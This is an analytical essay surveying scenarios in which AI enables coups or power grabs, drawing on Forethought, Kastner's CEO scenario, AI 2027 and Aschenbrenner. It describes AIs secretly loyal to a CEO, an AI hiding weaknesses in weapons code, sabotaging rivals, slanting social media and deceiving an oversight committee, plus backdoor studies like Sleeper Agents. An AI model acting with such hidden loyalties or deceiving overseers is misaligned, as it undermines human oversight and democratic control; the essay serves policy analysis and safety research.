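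Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions was 1.9 points, down from 12.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

AI already beats professional canvassers at persuading strangers by text, but being "as good as a typical lobbyist" may be harder than that suggests, because lobbyists talk to officials they know, about subjects those officials understand, while someone else argues the opposite. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. For public opinion, the fading of persuasive effects matters less if people keep talking to the AI. In *AI 2027*, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend by July 2027. The experiments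 measure how well a stranger persuades a paid participant in a quarter of an hour, so they don't show what a trusted daily companion with a hidden instruction would do over a year.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Everyone in these experiments faced the AI alone, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks is the wrong way to picture the future. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. If AI can cure ageing by 2029, he writes, other people should have far better defences by then too. He estimates that cleaner indoor air, rapid testing and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20, which would make the bioweapon attack at the end of the race scenario much less reliable. He also expects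 AI to help programmers remove bugs from critical software before attackers can use them.

These defences only work if people want them, and a very persuasive AI could convince the public not to bother with them. Buterin proposes a more varied media landscape and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to them. This AI would help its user analyse what the super-persuader says, and would be only slightly less intelligent than it. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages for rumours and dangerous links. He admits that getting this protection to everyone by 2027 would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and a few people inside the companies had it.

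The 2026 experiments support part of this. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, so an assistant that checked facts could do something they mostly could not. It would help less against an AI that used only true facts and left out the inconvenient ones.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could be sabotaging them, for example by lobbying for regulation. The AI researcher Abram Demski added that the best AIs would all be in one coalition by that point, so they would also invent the defences and could make them badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions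 that chatbots can encourage.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought analysis, was more hopeful. He suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare them with the AI's list. Missing a great idea would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the gap meant. He said that OpenAI isn't pursuing the best ideas for preventing a concentration of power either, and that the public hasn't concluded from this that the company is evil.

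Kokotajlo's main reply is strong for the race ending but doesn't cover the slowdown ending, where people know how to build an AI that obeys them. In that ending, a rival company's assistant could have told users that the popular new chatbot was trying to improve their opinion of AI, but they have no such assistant because the government has already merged the leading companies into one project. Buterin's defence therefore depends on competitors surviving, and he opposes the idea that one well-meaning company should win the race.

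Kokotajlo agreed with him about that. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion, as long as at least one of them had an AI that was really on people's side. But he expected that taking the time to build such an AI would put a company more than three months behind.

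## Using AI loyal to a few people to seize power

Lobbying and persuasion leave people able to say no. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can obstruct orders and workers can strike, so even a dictator needs the support of many people. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Forethought's Tom Davidson, host Rob Wiblin brings up the old saying that no one rules alone. Vladimir Putin, for example, can't collect taxes himself. Davidson worries that someone with enough obedient AI could rule alone.

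A small group might seize power illegitimately through an AI-enabled coup, in which it relies on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. Forethought considers AI that can do both desk work and physical work, such as controlling robots that replace soldiers.

### What plotters have needed from soldiers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Singh argues that most soldiers don't want to shoot their own countrymen, so during a coup attempt they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince soldiers that the coup will succeed. They take the radio station, announce that the old government has fallen and wait to see whether anybody contradicts them. Some invite the top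 generals to a meeting, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

Davidson imagines a coup plotter with a tenth of the army, while most of the other soldiers prefer the government. If those soldiers can't find out what their colleagues think, and everything they hear suggests that the coup has succeeded, they go along with it, so a small faction can win. American soldiers would be much harder to persuade, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

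Holding power takes cooperation, as seizing it does. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana that left so many parts of society dissatisfied that the military eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. AI could remove the need for cooperation at both stages. Robots could replace soldiers, and AI workers could keep a country running through a general strike. The new ruler could then even replace the allies who had helped him.

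### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. The first is singular loyalty, meaning AI that openly obeys one leader instead of an institution or the law. This can arise without anyone plotting to seize power. In one example, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical orders as well, but managers argue successfully that this would hurt productivity. In another, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The robots have to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled what they should do when the two conflict.

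An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while it advances the interests of one person or group. An AI company's leaders are in the best position to plant such a loyalty, and they might only have to do it once, in the AIs that carry out the company's research. Those AIs can pass the loyalty on to the next generation they build, and it can eventually reach the software that runs a tank.

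Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. This would be dangerous even if no army or ministry used AI. Davidson expects a leading company to be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of a model at least as good as the top human experts. A leader who quietly took 1% of the computing power would have a million or more copies working on how to seize power. The company would probably keep such a model from the public for safety reasons, and might give most employees a restricted version. A CEO could still demand full access, arguing that it would make him more productive.

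The three dangers reinforce one another. The researchers illustrate this with a short story in which the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces his human researchers with AIs that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the secret loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

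### Three routes, for presidents and for CEOs

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson describes three ways to take over a country. Someone can turn the existing army against the government, build a new armed force, or win office and then remove the limits on its power. The table shows what each would require.

| Route | What a head of state would need | What a company leader would need |
|---|---|---|
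| Military coup | Military AI that puts his orders above the law | A hidden loyalty in the military's AI, or enough hacking ability to take control of it |
| Self-built armed force | A personal guard of robots, bought by abusing procurement rules | A near-monopoly on AI, factories that can switch to weapons, and a government that reacts too late |
| Dismantling checks and balances | AI officials who carry out any order, and better political advice than his opponents get | A public office, or a hold over somebody who has one |

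A president starts with a big advantage on the first route because he already commands the armed forces. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal in the United States today to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. A company leader has no place in the chain of command, so he would need the army to depend on his products without knowing whom they serve. That is much more likely if the army has only one supplier.

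Another of Forethought's examples describes a military coup that doesn't need robots. Officers rely on AI for strategic advice, and most use the same system because it is the best. A few senior officials hack into it and use it to tell everyone in the military at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. The AI does the job of Singh's radio station, except that each officer believes he is getting private advice.

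The second route suits a company best. Forethought imagines a firm that automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the CEO orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Davidson points out that new weapons have often let small groups beat large ones, as English longbowmen did at Agincourt. He considers it new that somebody could develop the weapons and overthrow the government of the same country in one quick process. The weak point, as with OpenBrain's factories, is that building so much industry gives the government time to notice.

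On the third route, a leader wins an election and then fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main examples are Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. A CEO hasn't won an election, so he needs a politician to rule through, and Kastner's scenario shows how he might get one.

### The CEO who takes over quietly

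Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project rests on four assumptions. First, alignment works, so AIs end up with the goals their developers intend. Second, checking an AI's goals remains harder than setting them, so nobody detects the plot. Third, one company and one country have a commanding lead. Fourth, the CEO is power-hungry and takes power when he gets the chance.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how its developers could be sure they gave it the right ones. He thinks it is still fairly common for people at the leading AI companies to hold both. Safety researchers tend to doubt the first assumption, and Kastner thinks it may well be false.

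In July 2027, OpenBrain's CEO is frustrated with the government. He founded the company to cure cancer and perhaps death, and he expects officials to panic once they understand what he has built. They might nationalise OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. Kastner compares the CEO's position to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after the government no longer needed him and he began to oppose nuclear proliferation. The CEO wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, so his better and worse motives don't conflict.

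OpenBrain's CEO can't plant a hidden loyalty in an AI himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers. But by now Agent-3 does most of the company's software research, so he asks his own copy of it whether it could be done. In August he gives the order, telling himself that he can decide later whether to use the loyal AIs. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow OpenBrain's Spec, the document that sets out an AI's goals and rules and whose orders it takes, but its real goal is to do what the CEO wants.

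The government steps in a few weeks too late. The president creates the Oversight Committee, and the CEO loses his special access and has only one vote among several. Other members also consider seizing power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It then designs Agent-5 to be loyal to the CEO too.

In early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American competitors, but their AIs still compete for influence and limit what Agent-5 can do without giving itself away. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government that the country needs a single project to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to give the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. The arrangement is officially something like an equal partnership. After the rivals' audit finds nothing, officials attribute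 the other CEOs' complaints to envy, which Kastner says is partly true.

By late 2028, Agent-5 is used throughout the economy and the government. The Pentagon is reluctant to let it too close to weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to write simpler AIs to run them, and doesn't notice the weaknesses Agent-5 hides in the code. Almost everyone ambitious takes advice from Agent-5, which gives the CEO the best advice and occasionally fails his rivals at important moments. It also runs or writes the software that decides what people see on most social media sites, where good stories about the CEO spread slightly further than bad ones. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser.

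The CEO could now stage a military coup, but he has no reason to. He gradually replaces the president's advisers with his own people. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept the title. Congress passes a disastrous law and backs down when he urges it to. He runs a new Department of Space and gets other countries to accept that whoever reaches a part of space first owns it. The public slowly gets used to all this, and people joke about his dominance before anyone treats it as a fact.

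Ordinary people live well in this ending, with peace and excellent medicine. Kastner warns that it could go much worse, with possible outcomes including a harsher police state and genocide.

The team's guesses of a 2% to 20% chance that a CEO becomes dictator assume that AI doesn't take over by itself first. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 50% likely would have to halve them, to between 1% and 10%. The guesses cover every way a lone CEO might become dictator, so this particular scenario is far less likely. They don't include the additional chance of a takeover by a small group.

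### The same temptation in *AI 2027*

An appendix on power grabs in *AI 2027* makes many of the same points and refers readers to Forethought for more. It first discusses military coups. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army, whoever controls the AI holds power, and soldiers' willingness to fight no longer matters.

The appendix adds a scenario in which a CEO could act less cautiously than Kastner's does. If the Spec openly says that the AI should follow the CEO's orders, he can order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. This probably wouldn't break any law, so training an AI to obey the law would not be enough to stop him.

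In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, several people at the top of OpenBrain fantasise in November 2027 about using loyal AIs to seize power, but nobody acts. Conscience stops some of them. Others fear that their allies or the AIs will betray them, and they don't want to deceive the alignment team while it is trying to save their lives. All of them have excuses for seizing power. Company leaders tell themselves that they must act before the president makes the AIs loyal to him, and the president tells himself that nobody voted for the CEO.

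Two other things protect OpenBrain here. The company has gone back to a model that reasons in plain English that people can read, so a secret loyalty is much harder to hide. The Oversight Committee also takes charge before anybody has planted one. Every member has to approve changes to the Spec, which now forbids the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change future AIs' goals. In Kastner's story, the committee arrives after the CEO has acted and has no readable model, so its rules protect him.

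Even the honest committee is a problem for democracy, because it controls the most powerful AI in the country and nobody elected most of its members. Another appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the committee would eventually have to either give up that power or use it to end democracy. A member could warn Congress, and a divided committee couldn't turn the AIs against Congress. But some members might have broken the law while gaining power and fear what an AI investigator would find if they gave up control. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible, and expects that the members would already have fought over this among themselves in 2028, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

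### Soldiers who won't give up command

Forethought expects generals, who know what a coup is, to be careful about handing weapons to software they can't check, but it also expects competition to wear down that caution. Millions of AI researchers would be inventing new weapons very quickly, and a country that waited could lose a war. Warnings about coups may seem theoretical by comparison. A plotter also wouldn't need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past if they could keep the others out.

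Current military practice helps prevent a coup only while humans operate the weapons, because the AI follows instructions and the operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Once the machines act alone, preventing a coup would mean building them to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal, and commanders may not want weapons that can do this.

The objection is strong against the dates. In *AI 2027* itself, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's first purchases from OpenBrain, and robots that can replace infantry have to be designed, built and tested first. The objection is weaker against Kastner's plot, where the CEO never uses the weapons. He needs politicians to take an AI's advice, which is much easier to imagine by 2028.

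### Finding a hidden loyalty

Crude versions of hidden behaviour already exist. Davidson cites "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when it saw that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it saw 2024. He thinks today's systems aren't clever enough to keep up a sophisticated deception, and that testing such a model on a million inputs would probably reveal something odd. He expects future systems to deceive people at least as well as human spies, some of whom fool their colleagues for years.

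He also compares secret loyalties with scheming, in which an AI might develop secret goals by accident. A loyalty that somebody works hard to plant and conceal should be easier to produce than secret goals that nobody intended, so anyone who takes scheming seriously has to take secret loyalties at least as seriously.

A 2026 conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who can only study a model's answers miss them. It also describes a leading model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This habit might not be deliberate, and outsiders noticed it, so the case is very different from Agent-5.

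Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have some advantages too. To plant a loyalty, somebody has to change the training data, the model's weights or the systems that train it, and a company can guard all of these. This is more reassuring about foreign spies than about CEOs, because a CEO can change the security that a spy would have to get past.

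Whether an audit works depends mostly on how far ahead the company is. The rivals' audit in Kastner's scenario fails because their AIs are weaker than the one they are testing. If the gap were closer to the five weeks it took another company's public model to match Claude Mythos at hacking, the auditors' AI would be about as good as the suspect's, and the plot would be much riskier. Kastner accepts that a takeover gets harder when several teams stay close in capability. One reader asked the AI Futures Project for versions of the story with two or three equal companies, or with proper security against insiders. Those would test the idea better than the version where everything goes right for the CEO.

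### A dispute about persuasion

The longest argument in the comments on the AI Futures Project scenario was about whether slightly biased social media and a little sabotage of opponents could make a CEO the ruler of the world. One commenter doubted it, arguing that many people push hard for power and the losers would notice if strange things kept happening to them. The commenter added that TikTok could have tried much the same a few years ago, and was probably never able to put a pro-Beijing candidate in office.

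The commenter guessed that such methods would multiply the CEO's odds by ten at most. A 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would become odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. A 10% chance would become about 53%. So a lot depends on how well placed he is before the AI helps him. Kastner said he should perhaps have stressed that the CEO already has power and prestige, and might have risen a long way by luck and political skill alone. The commenter replied that a 10% chance without any secret loyalty would be alarming enough, and that the secret loyalty would then be a distraction.

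Kastner also argued that Agent-5 could tailor its nudges to each person across the internet, and that the CEO would get the credit for many of AI's benefits. An earlier draft ended in a military coup, but he dropped that ending because an AI that could beat the human army with robots could probably find a less heavy-handed way to win.

Another commenter thought Agent-5 would only need to be as good at politics as the best humans, because millions of copies would be working together, just as a million robots with expert fighting skills could probably defeat the US Army though one could not. This didn't convince the sceptic. But after a reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027, the sceptic gave the plot a better than even chance with an AI that good.

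One commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer, seeing good evidence that AI can shift the views of large groups but none that it can get a particular person to do a particular thing. Experiments on political persuasion fit this, since they mostly measure average changes of opinion that fade within months. The scenario needs a president to appoint one man and then keep listening to him. In answer, someone else suggested that an AI running a company's experiments can slant the results, so that managers reach the intended conclusion by themselves, without being charmed into it.

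### Trusting the AI that wins

The CEO has to trust an AI whose goals he can't inspect. Kastner points out that an AI seizing power for the CEO would look basically the same from the outside as one using him until it no longer needs him. The plan also depends on an AI that is very good at hiding its goals and passing them to its successor. As a commenter noted, secretly giving the next model the CEO's goals is about as hard as giving it any others, so he has given his AI a reason to develop the skill it would need to betray him.

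Forethought's researchers still count it as a coup risk when plotters wrongly believe that their AI is loyal. The plotters might take over a country and then lose it to the AI, which would hardly be better for everyone else than the plotters keeping control.

Kastner hopes the danger might deter people. It would probably deter careful ones, such as the OpenBrain executives in *AI 2027* who decide to wait, but a CEO who has convinced himself that he is saving humanity seems less likely to worry. Another reader wondered whether it might be easier to make an AI obey one person than to give it a complicated set of values. The reply was that nobody knows how to do either for an AI much smarter than people.

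If alignment turns out to be hard, governments may have to coordinate a slowdown to solve it. Kastner expects the inspectors brought in for the slowdown to also get in the way of a CEO scheming to seize power.

### Who controls a real lab

The CEO in Kastner's scenario needs only a few obedient employees, because he already has wide permissions and OpenBrain never made security a priority. Kastner notes that in a better-run company, even the CEO would have only the access his job required, and sensitive changes would need approval from several people.

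OpenAI's founders worried about this problem early. In an email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk and Sam Altman against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". OpenAI's nonprofit board was partly a response to that fear. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days because most of the staff threatened to leave, which could have ruined the company. Once AIs do most of the work, employees will have much less leverage when they threaten to resign, whether they want to keep a CEO or stop one from seizing power.

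Anthropic's structure makes it harder for one person to take charge. Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's dual-class shares describes the details in its filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders have a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They can give away most of their equity and keep that vote, which they lose only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can change by amendment.

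Anthropic's structure is a real check compared with OpenBrain's. No founder alone holds the 50.1%, and a CEO who misbehaved would answer to a board that outsiders mostly chose. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg personally controls most of the votes. But public shareholders would be almost powerless at Anthropic too, and its seven founders would have a lot of control if they acted together. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover is more likely if one counts small groups as well as lone CEOs. Rose Hadshar, Davidson's co-author, similarly told Qureshi in an interview that AIs intensely loyal to a few people at the top could replace a company's staff, or that rival factions at the top could fight each other.

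Voting rights also matter less to this plot than they seem to, because Kastner's CEO never asks his board for anything. His success depends on whether one person can change how the next model is trained without a colleague seeing it, and a share structure doesn't settle that. The outside researchers now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI address this risk more directly, provided their access covers the CEO's own use of the models.

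### Safeguards, and leaders who might remove them

Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. He wants the Spec to apply to every powerful model, including those a company uses internally, so that no CEO has an AI that obeys every order. He also wants the security system to have so many independent layers that no single person or AI understands all of it.

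Forethought's proposals fall into three groups, the first of which is rules. AI should follow the law and also refuse to plant secret loyalties, which the law may not forbid. Military AI should come from several companies, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, the researchers suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens and should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

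The second group is technical. Companies should assign different stages of training to different teams and have several people review the code. They can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, keep copies in several places and check regularly that nobody has altered the weights. Auditors should see the training data and the code as well as the model. Companies should also have an internal team try to plant a secret loyalty, to find out whether anybody notices.

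The third is to spread access. Forethought wants AI skills such as political strategy to be available to the public where possible, so that a president's opponents get advice as good as his. It would keep weapons design from the public but let several parts of government oversee it. Restricting a dangerous ability to one small group may keep it from terrorists, but it is the worst arrangement for preventing a coup.

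Rules to stop an AI from helping with a coup are hard to write, because someone has to decide what the law means when a president and a court disagree. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person has too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee can use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own interpretation, a clever plotter may find a loophole. Forethought has no clean solution, but recommends testing the AI in advance on a very large number of unusual cases.

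*AI 2027* suggests that military AIs could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Davidson's remarks to AXRP show a gap in that idea. He said that if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing by default, the 10% would be enough to seize power. Staying out is safe only if somebody has checked nearly all of the machines for secret loyalties, or if human soldiers can still defeat the unchecked ones.

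The most basic objection to safeguards is that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could remove them first. Davidson and his co-authors accept that this could happen, but they offer several replies. A government can't on its own rewrite its contract with an AI company, and other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. Many would-be dictators are opportunists who might never try without an easy chance. And as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to want protection from everyone else.

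That last reply works only until one company is clearly ahead. Its leaders then know who would benefit from weak safeguards, so the agreement has to come earlier. Having more than one company also helps, because the others can object. Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, although a merger could ease the race between companies and make models harder to steal. With one project, the army has only one supplier, and nobody outside it has AI good enough to check the project. In Kastner's story, the CEO uses the merger in early 2028 to get rid of the last people who suspect him.

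## When and how governments step in

In Kastner's scenario, the CEO gets rid of his last rivals because a president agrees to merge them into OpenBrain. Governments play a part in most of these scenarios, but the writers disagree about how soon officials act and how much control they take. The table runs roughly from the latest intervention to the earliest, measured by how far the research has got rather than by date. A company that has automated its research can make what would ordinarily be years of progress while officials negotiate a contract.

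| Text | What the government does | How far AI has got by then | What the state ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark (2017) | Nothing that works | Superhuman within a day | Less and less, as the Omegas' world government grows |
| Kastner (2025) | Joins an Oversight Committee in autumn 2027 | AIs do the research and secretly serve the CEO | Seats on a committee that the AI manipulates |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Tightens a contract from February 2027, takes joint control in October | Algorithms improve three times as fast as normal in February, and about fifty times by autumn | A share in running OpenBrain |
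| Three-company race (2026) | Passes a testing law in mid-2027 | Agents on public sale automate much of software engineering | Models to test |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Merges the labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028 | On the brink of an intelligence explosion | Control of the project |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | Signs a treaty with China in 2029 | Companies have not yet set off a runaway explosion | A view of all frontier research, without ownership |

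### Washington's contract with OpenBrain

In *AI 2027*, the White House gets most of its power over OpenBrain through a defence contract. The Pentagon signs it in late 2026 as an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from much of ordinary procurement law, and gives it a high-priority rating. Officials then keep adding to it.

| Date | What the government does | By what means |
|---|---|---|
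| February 2027 | Sets new security requirements and, after China steals Agent-2, adds military and intelligence staff to the security team | Contract |
| May 2027 | Requires security clearances within two months for everyone working on the models | Contract |
| August 2027 | Orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and plans to give it rivals' data centres if America's lead is in danger | White House orders; the Defense Production Act (DPA), held in reserve |
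| October 2027 | Puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee | Amendment to the contract |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | Shuts down five rivals' AGI projects and moves most of their chips to OpenBrain | The DPA, with the rivals' consent |

In February the president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, and in October the president takes joint control of it. Between those decisions, the company makes algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take roughly nine years.

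By August the few officials who know about the models are as gloomy as people were during the worst of the Cold War. Diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. A much smaller group thinks about what to do if an AI stops obeying. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy. Nobody knows how to prevent that, but the government and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for the data centres.

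The October leak then gives the White House a reason to ask for more. Officials worry that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, that a private company has become too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. They respond by setting up the Oversight Committee, which they can do without Congress's approval by amending the contract.

The Committee must decide immediately whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits on its vote. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, where humans go extinct in 2030, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, where people still run the world. Although two changed votes are enough to switch the outcome, the government's presence guarantees very little, because its representatives depend on the company's researchers, and later on its AIs, to understand what they are voting on.

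### The forced merger

OpenBrain slows down by replacing Agent-4, which could make AI research 70 times faster, with Safer-1, which makes it only 20 times faster but reasons in English that people can read. The company loses its lead as DeepCent, the Chinese company, catches up.

To regain the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. American companies own about 70%, but the other 20 points are in small clusters or used for work too important to interrupt.

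In AI 2027, the state takes effective control of OpenBrain's rivals without buying them, which the scenario calls soft nationalisation. The transfer goes smoothly because the rivals' chief executives agree not to sue and accept token payments for their chips. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. They also trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does, so they have a reason to want to be inside the project. If they resisted, according to the scenario, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

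The merger also makes the safety work possible, because with two and a half times as much computing power OpenBrain can go back to a weaker, more readable model. But OpenBrain now owns the five American companies that were best placed to notice something wrong there.

### Who sits on the Oversight Committee

After the merger, the Committee consists of five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the president. Its formal orders to the AIs override those of any single project leader. The executives who have thought least about superintelligence bargain badly and end up with titles that will matter much less in a few months.

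The public knows little about this. At town halls in September 2028, people ask the vice president who controls the AIs. He refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand the technology, and his answer mostly satisfies the audience.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe the slowdown ending as muddling through, helped by luck and by virtuous people winning power struggles. They don't endorse many of the choices in it, and they don't offer the Committee as a model. They expect the Committee either to give up its power or to use it against democracy, because it controls the AIs and most of its members never stood for election.

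The scenario presents Congress as a source of some hope if the Committee splits. A larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and power that has spread to Congress could keep spreading until it reaches the public. To keep its power, the Committee has to hide how much it has. Cheap, honest AI would let anyone investigate who runs the country, so the Committee would have to keep such AI away from people permanently. The scenario treats this as subverting democracy even if elections go on as before. A footnote compares the Committee to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation that can shape all later ones as it pleases.

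### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge earlier and more completely. In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and compares it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of how officials will behave on the response to COVID in the spring of 2020. The mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows when Aschenbrenner was buying masks, and a few weeks later the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks Washington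 will ignore AI in the same way until something frightening happens, such as an AI hacking critical systems or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He dates the change of mood to about 2026 or 2027, the government project to 2027 or 2028, and the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner doesn't necessarily expect the military to employ the researchers. The labs might work with the government as Boeing does with the Pentagon, or they might form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as AI companies made "voluntary" promises to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power.

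Aschenbrenner thinks espionage alone is reason enough for the Project, because only the government can vet the staff and guard the data centres well enough to keep out China's spies. He also argues that no CEO should command what will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. A CEO with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them.

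He also worries about how fast events would move. If safety tests looked ambiguous and spies reported that China had stolen the model, somebody would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and he doubts that competing companies would choose well. He thinks only a government could keep superintelligence out of the hands of North Korea or terrorists, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects. He isn't confident that officials would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is closer to "praying for the best".

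The Chinese theft in *AI 2027* is the kind of scandal that Aschenbrenner expects to bring on the Project, but the White House responds with tighter security and cyberattacks on DeepCent, and leaves OpenBrain a private company. The merger comes nine months later and looks much as he describes, with chief executives agreeing because they can see what might happen otherwise. It still falls within his timeline, which gives the government until 2028.

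### Critics of the race

Washington heard about the AI race with China partly from companies that supply AI to the military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how two of them, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. In the same period, Scale won a $249 million defence deal and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest, through his investment fund. These interests are a reason to check the numbers, though they don't make the warning false.

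Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow China as well. If he is right, the leader's own speed creates much of the pressure to race. Aschenbrenner's claims about stolen secrets support this, because a lab that leaks its breakthroughs helps its rival advance. Aschenbrenner would lock down the labs and then go fast, while Kokotajlo would go slower.

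### Who checks the president?

Aschenbrenner makes a conservative case for government control. He argues that the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, while the special governance structures at AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He sees no reason to prefer relying on a benevolent CEO.

Forethought's analysis of coups makes this look less safe, because heads of state are among its most likely plotters. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a president might carry out a coup. He argues that military AIs should answer to him because he is commander-in-chief. If their developers trained them mostly to follow orders and only half-heartedly to follow the law, they might carry out any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. He could also replace officials with loyal AIs until the entire executive branch pursued his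 agenda.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in the Lawfare essay *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI might let a president supervise the millions of officials in the executive branch. Some American lawyers have long held that the Constitution gives the president complete control of that branch, but in practice no president could supervise so many people.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest in its treatment of generals. He sees that AI would free a CEO from needing his employees, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to a president and his officers. The institutions he trusts depend on people who can say no, and the Project would build the systems that replace those people.

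His comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar problem. Kokotajlo points out that no president could use the bomb to become dictator of his own country, because it doesn't help in a domestic power struggle, whereas superintelligence would. He worries that the president and a CEO might fight over who commands the AIs, and that the winner could rule America.

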